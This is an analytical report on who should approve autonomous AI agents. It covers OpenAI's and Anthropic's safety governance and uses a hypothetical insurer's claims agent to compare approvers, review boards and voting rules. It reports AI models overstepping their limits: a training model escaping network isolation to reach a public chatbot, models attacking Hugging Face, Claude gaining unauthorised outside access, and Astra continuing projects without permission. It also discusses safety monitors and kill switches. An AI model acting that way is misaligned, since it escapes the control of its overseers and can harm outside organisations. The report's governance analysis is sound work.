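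An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, then recommends deployment, further tests or stronger safeguards. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

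OpenAI also allows marginal-risk arguments, but it attaches conditions instead of requiring a more senior approver. It may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's riskier model only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's conduct and finds that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions restrict what the company may do more than Anthropic's rule does, but the same executive decides whether OpenAI has met them.

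OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, leaves this chain unchanged. Its section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC answerable for compliance with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments. The newer document adds one useful duty, to record why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

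OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who produce the evidence. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of the Preparedness team had left the role. OpenAI had divided the team's work among several other teams and put all safety governance under SAG. This may have brought the tests closer to the engineers who need them, but it left less of the work with one senior person who could raise the alarm. The May 2026 framework mentions a Head of Preparedness, so OpenAI either kept the position or restored it.

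In 2023, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain capability. The 2025 decision-making rules do not mention the board.

### Safety cases as evidence for approval

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular deployment. A safety case resembles the "autonomy case" that Feng and colleagues want developers to submit to a certifier.

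A company that wants to show its research agent will not attack another company could argue that the agent lacks the ability, that it reliably follows instructions forbidding such attacks, that monitors would stop it in time, or that it has no route to the outside network. Each claim needs its own test. To test the monitors, OpenAI suggests training a deliberately hostile agent and measuring how often they catch it. Separating the claims helps an approver see which ones the argument depends on. If it depends entirely on network isolation, the approver can ask who has tried to get past the isolation and how hard they tried.

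OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026, and every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved one, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). On 29 September the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. They recommend that several senior leaders, such as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for a training run, and that each of them can veto it (IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*).

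These vetoes would resemble the Pentagon's unanimous review of autonomous weapons more than SAG's advisory role. The research leader's veto would be less valuable than the other two because that person would also be accountable for the run. But the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, and OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

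OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages of deployment: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so employee use now has its own approval step. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear how many reach either body.

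The table sets out the published arrangements at both companies.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Who is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | CEO and RSO | CEO or RSO | Board and trust, afterwards |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Internal experts | CEO, RSO, board and trust | Any of the four | – |
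| OpenAI: deployment (2025 framework) | SAG | CEO or designee | Board, by reversing the decision | SSC, unless it chooses to review |
| OpenAI: reinforcement-learning run (September 2026 guidelines) | Leaders accountable for the safety case | Several senior leaders | Each of those leaders | – |

### OpenAI's classification of its models

After the Hugging Face break-in, critics argued that the models responsible had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI's published policy was to halt development of any such model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the threshold when Nolan asked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and under the SSC's oversight.

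A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading covered the July models, but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. The second criterion doesn't include that phrase, so it gives critics a better argument. In September, OpenAI said a later model was the first it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not applied the label to the July models.

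Nolan also recounts a similar dispute from February. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for cyberattacks, and critics said that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that this level required. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. In both disputes, the company's interpretation of its own threshold determined which safeguards it had to apply.

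### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

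These measures caused delays, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not name an approver, so outsiders cannot tell whether SAG asked for the pauses, the CEO overruled anyone or the board committee intervened. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it was still only planning the update, although it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

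In the next incident, on 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. A human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes an OpenAI statement that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

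A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for its highest-priority alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If a breach of network isolation counted as highest priority, as it surely should have, staff missed that limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Monitoring software can also trigger the order automatically, which should help when staff are unsure whether they have the authority to stop a job.

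The best evidence that OpenAI's process can end in refusal is GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission. These are the faults that matter in the highest tier. OpenAI acted on these test results, not in response to the escape a week earlier, which involved a different model. Still, the decision came during weeks of bad publicity about uncontrolled agents, when refusing may have been easier for the company than usual.

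Anthropic's process has had no comparable public test. The company says its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

### How independent are the approvers?

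Anthropic's trust has the best claim to independence of all these bodies. Its trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly, so they do not profit as shareholders when a model goes on sale. They elect most of the directors, which gives them real influence over who runs the company. But this influence is slow to take effect, and the trustees usually learn about a Risk Report only after the decision. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

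Fortune reported that the seven co-founders, including CEO Dario Amodei, hold a single share through their own company that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. This protects Amodei from investors who might want to punish him, whether for a pause or for recklessness. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing the vote. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a launch, but they would still keep a fifth of very large holdings.

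The RSO's independence is more doubtful. This officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. A strict separation of duties would divide these tasks among several people. Anthropic partly remedies this by letting staff report violations to another executive and by sending any report about the RSO's own conduct to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy does not stop the CEO from dismissing an RSO who refuses a launch.

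At OpenAI, the executive who receives SAG's advice also appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and need that executive's agreement to stay on, so a member who keeps recommending delay has reason to worry about reappointment. Turnover among senior safety staff has also been high. OpenAI moved one head of Preparedness to other work without a public announcement, and his successor left the role in 2025 after less than a year, saying he wanted to return to building software. Neither change shows that the company punished anyone for objecting.

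The SSC is further from management because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The board also has express power to reverse a decision, which is more direct than any power Anthropic's policy gives its own board over an ordinary Risk Report. But none of the three statements about Astra mentions the board using that power.

### Why executives keep the final decision

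The companies give several reasons for this arrangement in their documents. One is that the technology changes too fast for a board to follow. In 2024, Anthropic dropped the idea of having its board approve safety tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed so often. Another is that outside reviewers are not ready. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment, since no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them.

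Anthropic does not bind itself to fixed limits, mainly because of competition. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This supports leaving room for judgement, but it does not explain why executives, who feel the competitive pressure most directly, should make the judgement. Anthropic partly concedes this point in its exception for marginal risk. It also acknowledges in the policy that third parties should probably decide, in the long term, which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

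Critics mostly object that outsiders cannot check how executives use their discretion. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed that its July models were Critical, and whether it would have adequate safeguards before continuing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the Hugging Face attack did not cross the threshold, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI has since given access to four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they have less access than CEO Sam Altman promised. The assessors' job is to investigate and publish, and OpenAI still makes the decisions.

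OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" keeps a committee from blocking a launch, or an urgent safety fix, indefinitely by never finishing its review. A deadline would solve that problem, but the rule goes much further and lets the CEO proceed without the committee's participation. OpenAI's guidelines for training now recommend giving several leaders a veto, so the company evidently believes that work can continue when leaders have that power. Under the 2025 framework, however, a single executive can still approve a release that SAG has advised against.

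## Who should hold the power to approve?

Whether a single executive should be able to overrule a safety committee depends on what an approver is for. An approver should know the system well enough to predict how it will fail, and should not gain personally from approving it. They need the power to refuse and to stop the system later. They should also be answerable for the result, meaning that someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences if it is a bad one.

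The power to stop a system is especially important for a standing approval, because most of the evidence about a system comes after it has started work. An approver who can refuse a system at the start but cannot halt it later must make their only decision when they have the least evidence.

These qualities conflict. The people who know a system best have usually built it or run it, so their budgets and reputations depend on its being used. Moving the decision further from them makes the approver more independent but less well informed. Distance can also distort answerability, because the public will blame a regulator for an accident it allowed, but hardly anyone will blame it for keeping a useful system off the market. No candidate has all four qualities, so the choice depends on whose weaknesses other people can make up for.

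### Five candidates

At the insurer, the manager who owns the system is the head of household claims, who knows which claims look simple but aren't and will be the first to hear when customers complain. This manager is already responsible for claims results, so is easy to hold to account. But the agent cuts the costs on which the manager's performance is judged, and someone who has spent a year arguing for a project is badly placed to look for reasons to reject it. A manager can reasonably approve an assistant that only drafts letters, but for the highest tier, the manager should make the request and someone else should decide it.

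A named executive with a wider remit can say no to a department and cannot claim afterwards that a committee made the decision. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advises AI companies against splitting ultimate responsibility for risk among several executives, mainly because splitting can dilute it. The objection to relying on one executive is that if that person is overconfident or badly briefed, no colleague has the authority to correct the mistake. This problem is most serious when the executive is the CEO, whom only the board can overrule.

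An internal committee can combine the knowledge of an engineer, a lawyer and a security specialist, and five people are harder to pressure than one. Its weakness is that it is harder to hold anyone accountable. Schuett quotes a common complaint about shared control: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Each member who voted for a bad system can say they relied on the others.

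One compromise is for the committee to examine the request and a named executive to decide it. That leaves one person answerable, but it offers little protection if the executive can ignore the committee at no cost, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows. It would work better if an executive who disagreed with the committee had to take the dispute to the board before going ahead. (How many members a committee needs and how they should vote are separate questions.)

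One person should be able to stop the system, no matter who approves it. A committee can take two weeks to review a request, but there may be only minutes to stop a runaway system. OpenAI's runaway training job in September 2026 went on longer partly because of doubt about whether to stop it. For the insurer, an unnecessary halt would add a day of overtime in the claims department, which is worth accepting to avoid a few hundred wrong refusals.

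The board of directors is the only body inside a company with authority over the CEO. Schuett notes that it can replace a CEO who repeatedly puts profit before safety, or block a partnership. The board is therefore the right body to make decisions in which every executive has a stake. But non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on executives for information. If the board had to approve each agent, it would mostly base its decisions on summaries written by the people who wanted the agent. It is better suited to deciding how much harm the company will accept and settling disputes escalated to it.

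An outside authority, such as a regulator, has no stake in the company's profits and can deal with risks that no single company controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as in an internal claims pipeline. In the second, several organisations share a platform and its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If the insurer's agent starts negotiating with repair firms' agents, it leaves the first setting, and the insurer's executives can no longer approve or stop everything that affects the outcome.

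The main objection to outside approval is that outsiders know too little. Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and an audit captures only one moment. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents, which partly solves the problem, but it still needs staff who understand them. It would also struggle to examine every claims agent in the country. Outside approval therefore makes most sense for the few kinds of system whose failures would mainly hurt people who have no contract with the company and no say in its decisions.

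### Dividing the work: three lines of defence

Many companies already divide responsibility for risk among several of these candidates. In the three lines of defence model, which became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line supports the first with specialist knowledge and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Schuett works out who would fill these roles at an AI developer, and the same division fits the claims agent.

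| | At an AI developer (Schuett) | For the insurer's claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research leads or product managers, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer | The head of claims makes the request; the chief operating officer decides it |
| Second line | Risk, legal and compliance teams; the chief risk officer is accountable for the process | The chief risk officer's team examines the request and can send an objection to the board |
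| Third line | Internal audit | Auditors check after launch whether the limits and monitoring work |
| Governing body | Board of directors | The board sets the acceptable level of harm and settles objections |

In the three lines model, the first line contributes knowledge and an accountable person, the second contributes some independence, and the third, internal audit, gives directors a source of information that the executives do not control. Internal auditors should not approve the agent, because they would later have to audit their own decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has both kinds of duty, fits the model badly.

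The model has well-known faults, several of which Schuett takes from studies of banks. First-line staff often have more to gain from profit than from caution. Second-line staff may be too close to first-line staff or lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what first-line staff choose to show them. The insurer could reduce this last problem by giving the risk team its own access to the agent's logs and a copy of the agent to test, so that the team does not have to rely on the claims department's presentation.

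There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did, though the survey was small and measured only perceptions. The best reason to use the model is that writing down who does what tends to reveal jobs that nobody is doing.

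### Evidence from software changes

The largest body of evidence on whether distant approvers prevent failures comes from ordinary software. Companies often require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve each change before engineers put it into use. The DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA), now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed technology workers about such practices for years. "DevOps" means close cooperation between the people who write software and those who run it.

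The early results appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analyzed more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes much more slowly. The approvals barely reduced failed changes and had no effect on how long teams took to recover from failures. Teams whose members reviewed one another's work performed better.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people and sorted their teams into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly the team restored service. Respondents whose organisations had a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. The researchers found no evidence that such a process was linked to fewer failures. Instead, the data supported the explanation that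 extra approvals slow teams down, so they release bigger batches of changes less often, and bigger batches fail more.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems, because two of the four measures are about speed. A board that meets fortnightly will push a team towards the bottom group even if it has no effect on failures. Unreliable teams may also acquire boards because they are unreliable, since DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, so they probably knew more about DevOps than most engineers and liked it more.

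It also matters which changes need approval. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who led the early surveys, concluded in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that outside approval was worse than no approval process at all, in a passage quoted by Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. That conclusion was about approval of every change. When organisations sent only high-risk changes to an outside approver, the researchers found no significant correlation with performance, according to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book. The finding on high-risk changes is more relevant to the highest autonomy tier, and it doesn't clearly support either side.

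Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, because it could obtain companies' own records. Its *Implementing technology change* analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Major changes, which usually got the most scrutiny, caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Major changes are harder to begin with, so this does not show that scrutiny failed. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and the FCA questioned how much assurance the boards gave. But firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Stable, familiar procedures may help even if a board's vote adds little. DORA's 2019 survey also suggests this, since respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in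 the top group.

None of this research is about AI agents. "Outside" in the DORA surveys means outside the team, so the results bear on executives and internal committees but not regulators. The surveys also measure failures that the company notices, such as a service going down, so wrongful refusals that no customer appealed would not count. And a change board approves individual changes rather than a whole class of decisions.

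The evidence gives reason to doubt that adding sign-off from someone distant from the work makes a system safer. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends review by colleagues for routine changes, extra scrutiny for high-risk ones, and a board that weighs business trade-offs such as speed against risk. The insurer could copy this arrangement. Engineers would check one another's minor fixes to the claims agent, and only changes that affected its limits, model or tools would go back to the approver.

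### Should anyone be able to approve full autonomy?

Some researchers argue that nobody should have the power to approve the most autonomous AI decisions. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints.

Mitchell and colleagues identified 14 values in research and product marketing, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how greater autonomy affects each one. They found that many risks grow. For example, errors build up over a long chain of steps, and an agent with access to more systems can leak more information. Their central argument is that people can no longer rely on the limits they set once an agent can create new code, because it can open routes that its developers never thought of. At lower levels of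 autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block its communication with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit over systems that leave people some control.

They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example is a strong argument for human approval of grave and irreversible acts, but a weaker one for a rule about code, because the false alarm did not involve computers writing code.

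Mitchell and colleagues respond to two views that oppose their own. One treats all agents alike, and they reply that separating the levels of autonomy makes it possible to single out the dangerous one. The other favors full autonomy because it could help explain human intelligence, or because highly general AI might help to end hunger or slow climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers could pursue such AI while always keeping some human control. That answer is persuasive if human control has few drawbacks, but less so where people are too slow or too error-prone to help, and they acknowledge that usefulness and efficiency can increase with autonomy. They also argue about the risks and benefits without measuring them.

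The definition also differs between their table of levels and the text. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, which would now cover ordinary coding assistants. The text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an assistant that runs code only inside a secure sandbox. On this second reading, the proposed ban would still allow much of the highest tier, including the insurer's agent, which works within enforced limits.

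Banning approval of such systems would not be enough to prevent them, either. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 had no approval to leave their test environment. Mitchell and colleagues call for better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. Even under a ban, an approver would still have to decide the narrower question of whether a given system had passed that verification.

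Other critics differ on whether the ban on full autonomy should be permanent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) rejects full autonomy outright, while *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) opposes deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development". The second position allows for later approval if the evidence improves. The certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues would put this into practice, because a certifier could raise an agent's permitted level of autonomy after new tests.

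The most defensible part of the prohibition is that no one should approve a system whose limits they cannot enforce. Such an approver's only power is to refuse, because they could not stop the system after approving it.

### Human responsibility in Singapore's framework

Singapore's government takes a middle position. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations that humans must remain accountable for agents, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It includes an arrangement in which the agent needs no approval during its task and people may audit its actions afterwards.

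IMDA worries that when many people and companies are involved in an agent, no one may end up responsible for it. One firm may supply the model, another the software around it, and a third may deploy the agent. IMDA therefore tells organisations to define each party's duties, including those of outside vendors. The insurer, for example, would need to settle in advance whether its software supplier must report a change of model. Otherwise the chief operating officer would be answerable for an agent that someone else could alter without telling them.

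IMDA treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in the agent's risk. It recommends that a person approve significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones, and that organisations regularly check whether this oversight still works. One concern is automation bias, which the digital ministry (MDDI) describes in its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, as over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past.

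### Who should approve the claims agent?

For ordinary household claims, the chief operating officer is a reasonable approver, who knows less about claims than the head of the department but can learn enough from the request and the risk team's tests. Because the chief operating officer still benefits from lower costs, the chief risk officer needs to be able to take objections to the board. If the risk officer objects, the agent should not start until the board's risk committee has decided. The chief operating officer remains accountable for the result, and the named person on each shift can still stop the agent.

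This arrangement relies on the insurer being able to correct mistakes. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent get one claim in ten wrong instead of one in a hundred. At 400 claims a day, that is 40 wrong decisions a day, or 200 if staff take five working days to notice. The insurer can then stop the agent, reopen the claims and pay what it owes, at most $1 million. Some customers will have had a miserable week or two, but nearly all of the financial harm can be repaired.

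Now suppose the insurer also wants the agent to order contractors to clear flooded houses and destroy damaged belongings, in 20 cases a day. With the same error rate and the same delay, ten families lose things that were worth saving. Halting the agent protects the next family but doesn't help those ten, and an accountable executive can only offer them compensation. Nearly all the protection has to come from the decision made before a house is cleared, and that decision depends on facts about the house that no executive or board could know when setting general limits.

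The best approver is then a loss adjuster who has seen the house or good photographs of it, and whose pay does not depend on how quickly it is cleared. The adjuster should approve each order separately, which takes this part of the job out of the highest tier. This is feasible at 20 cases a day. The agent can keep deciding ordinary claims by itself.

Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to require a person's approval. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails are harmless. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. If a pipe bursts at night and the agent has to find an adjuster before it sends a plumber, the house may flood. The insurer should let the agent send the plumber, because the worst likely mistake is an unnecessary bill.

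The hard cases are those where both acting and waiting could cause grave, permanent harm and a person would be too slow to choose. A standing approval may still be right in these cases, but the board, not the chief operating officer, should decide whether to give it. A regulator should also have to agree if the harm would fall on people who never accepted the risk.

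## How should a review body be composed, and how should it decide?

Before the insurer's chief operating officer can approve the claims agent, someone has to examine the request. A few people from the risk team may not know enough about statistics, security and customers to see what is wrong with it, so many organisations set up a review body with a wider membership. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss how companies that develop AI can design such a body, and most of the same choices apply to organisations that only use AI. They see the board as an extra layer of defence that partly duplicates other people's work, and they think its value depends mostly on who sits on it.

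### Inside or outside the organisation

The members of an internal body are employees, so they know whom to ask for information and how the organisation really works. But senior managers can dissolve the body, and a member who opposes a profitable product may be opposing the people who decide on promotions. An external body is a separate legal entity that works for the company under a contract. The contract can make the body's decisions binding, and the body can serve several companies and learn from all of them. But it takes longer to understand each company and depends more on what the company chooses to disclose. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to an external body because it would limit their power.

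Meta built the most elaborate example for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a limited company that contracts with the board's members. This makes it hard for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next budget, although Meta appointed the trustees.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body outside all the leading AI companies. It would judge whether each company had adequately explained in public who can stop its systems and who checks that person, but it would not approve the systems themselves. AI companies and large investors would pay a levy into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20% of the money. That cap requires at least five contributors, and since few companies work at the frontier, the plan probably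 depends on investors joining.

Between these extremes is a committee that belongs to the organisation but has outside members. West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, has had one since 2019 for the tools its data scientists build. Under its *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. It has no budget or legal existence of its own, and the commissioner's office provides its staff. This form suits the insurer too, because a separate legal entity would be excessive for a few agents, and a committee of employees would have nobody to speak for customers.

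### Appointment, removal and pay

A badly chosen membership can quickly end a review body, as happened at Google. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including a philosopher, a mathematician, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, discuss problems such as facial recognition, and publish a summary, but it had no power over any product. TIME reported that within a week, one person had declined the invitation and staff had petitioned against another. The meetings were due to start in April, but Google ended the council on the 4th of that month.

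Schuett and colleagues recommend that a special committee with enough time and expertise select the first members. Such a committee could have asked Google's employees about the candidates before the company announced them. The body is more independent if it fills later vacancies itself. But members may choose people who think as they do, so the insurer might let the body propose candidates and the board of directors reject them.

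Rules on removal matter at least as much, because a member who can lose the seat for an unwelcome opinion isn't independent. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three-year terms and would let only a majority of the other members remove someone. Reappointment can undermine either rule, because an executive who decides whether members may serve again, as at OpenAI, can get rid of critics by not reappointing them. Limiting members to a single, longer term would avoid this.

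Pay creates a similar pressure. Axon, the company best known for the Taser, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board had two official meetings a year, so a member could earn about $15,000, which is unlikely to stop anyone from criticizing the company. Members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure salaries, so it matters much more how independent the person paying them is from the company.

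### Expertise, and the people affected

Most boards need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, according to Schuett and colleagues. They also note that executives take senior members more seriously, while junior people often do the actual work. The West Midlands committee initially had too little technical knowledge. For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten of its members, six police staff and data scientists, and ten representatives of community groups. In 2019 and 2020, the data scientists tried to explain their models to members who had no background in statistics, and it did not work very well. Discussion improved after the committee recruited statisticians and data scientists, but one of the other members said they no longer needed to understand some of the technical material.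 The committee therefore now relies on a few people to notice technical faults.

One of the force's models predicted which known offenders would move on to very harmful crimes. Between September 2021 and April 2022, it was right about 92% of people. It flagged 75% of those who moved on to such crimes and correctly cleared 93% of those who did not. But only 38% of the people it flagged did so, which a reviewer who looks only at overall accuracy would miss. These figures are consistent if about 5% of the people scored moved on to such crimes. Out of 1,000 people, the model would then flag about 41 correctly and 66 wrongly. The 38% figure was worse than in the first tests, and the force reported this to the committee in November 2022. The minutes record no comment on it from any member, but they are not a full transcript, so someone may have raised the point.

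A body also needs members who know how wrong decisions affect people. The community representatives often did not know what the committee was for, and thought they would need technical knowledge to take part. The committee and the police mainly wanted the representatives' experience of how policing affects people, which data scientists cannot get from a dataset. For the insurer, a good choice would be an adviser from a consumer charity, who would know, for example, that many people give up after a second request for receipts. One adviser cannot speak for every customer, so the other members should not leave questions about customers to her alone.

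### Size, quorum and conflicts of interest

Schuett and colleagues suggest that the number of members should grow with the workload. They report that Google's council had eight members, Microsoft's internal ethics committee 20 and Meta's board 22. A larger body can include more kinds of knowledge and handle more cases. Members of a smaller body talk more easily and agree sooner, but a single conflict of interest has more effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose five to seven members, which is probably enough for the insurer.

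The quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid vote. In a body of five with a quorum of three, two people can approve a system if only three attend and the rule is a majority of those present. If the rule is a majority of the whole membership, approval always takes three votes. The insurer should also decide which kinds of knowledge must be present, because three lawyers could otherwise form a quorum with no one able to read the test results. If the quorum is too high, the body may be unable to meet and respond to an emergency.

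Members must abstain when they have a conflict of interest. At the insurer, this would exclude anyone who built the agent, reports to the head of claims or earns a bonus from the savings. If approval needs three votes from five members and one abstains, three of the remaining four must approve, which makes approval harder. The insurer should therefore appoint substitutes in advance, chosen by someone outside the department making the request. Proxy voting, in which an absent member asks a colleague to vote on their behalf, is a poor solution because one person's judgement then counts twice, and Meta's board forbids it.

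### The arithmetic of group judgement

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a group can add to one person's judgement, and how easily it can lose that advantage. Suppose five reviewers each judge a request correctly 70% of the time, whether the system is good or bad, and none of them influences another. A majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

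The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the five reviewers can be right. The group is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for each member. Three such reviewers would be right about 78% of the time, and seven about 87%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general argument in 1785.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases all five adopt one opinion, perhaps because the chair speaks first, and that this opinion is right 70% of the time. In those cases, the group is no more accurate than a single reviewer, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.7, or about 80%. Adding members can make up the loss, but it takes nine reviewers who copy this often to do as well as five who never do. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, accuracy could not exceed 91%.

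An organisation that fears bad approvals may want to require more than a majority. The table shows the effect on both kinds of mistake.

| Votes needed to approve | Bad system approved: independent | Bad system approved: with copying | Good system blocked: independent | Good system blocked: with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 11% | 47% | 42% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 9% | 83% | 67% |

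If all five must agree to approve a system, independent reviewers let a bad one through only when all five are wrong, which happens 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time. With copying, the figure is about 9%, nearly 40 times as high, because one wrong opinion is enough whenever the others follow it. Under the same rule, independent reviewers would also block about 83% of good systems, since one mistaken objection is enough to stop a system.

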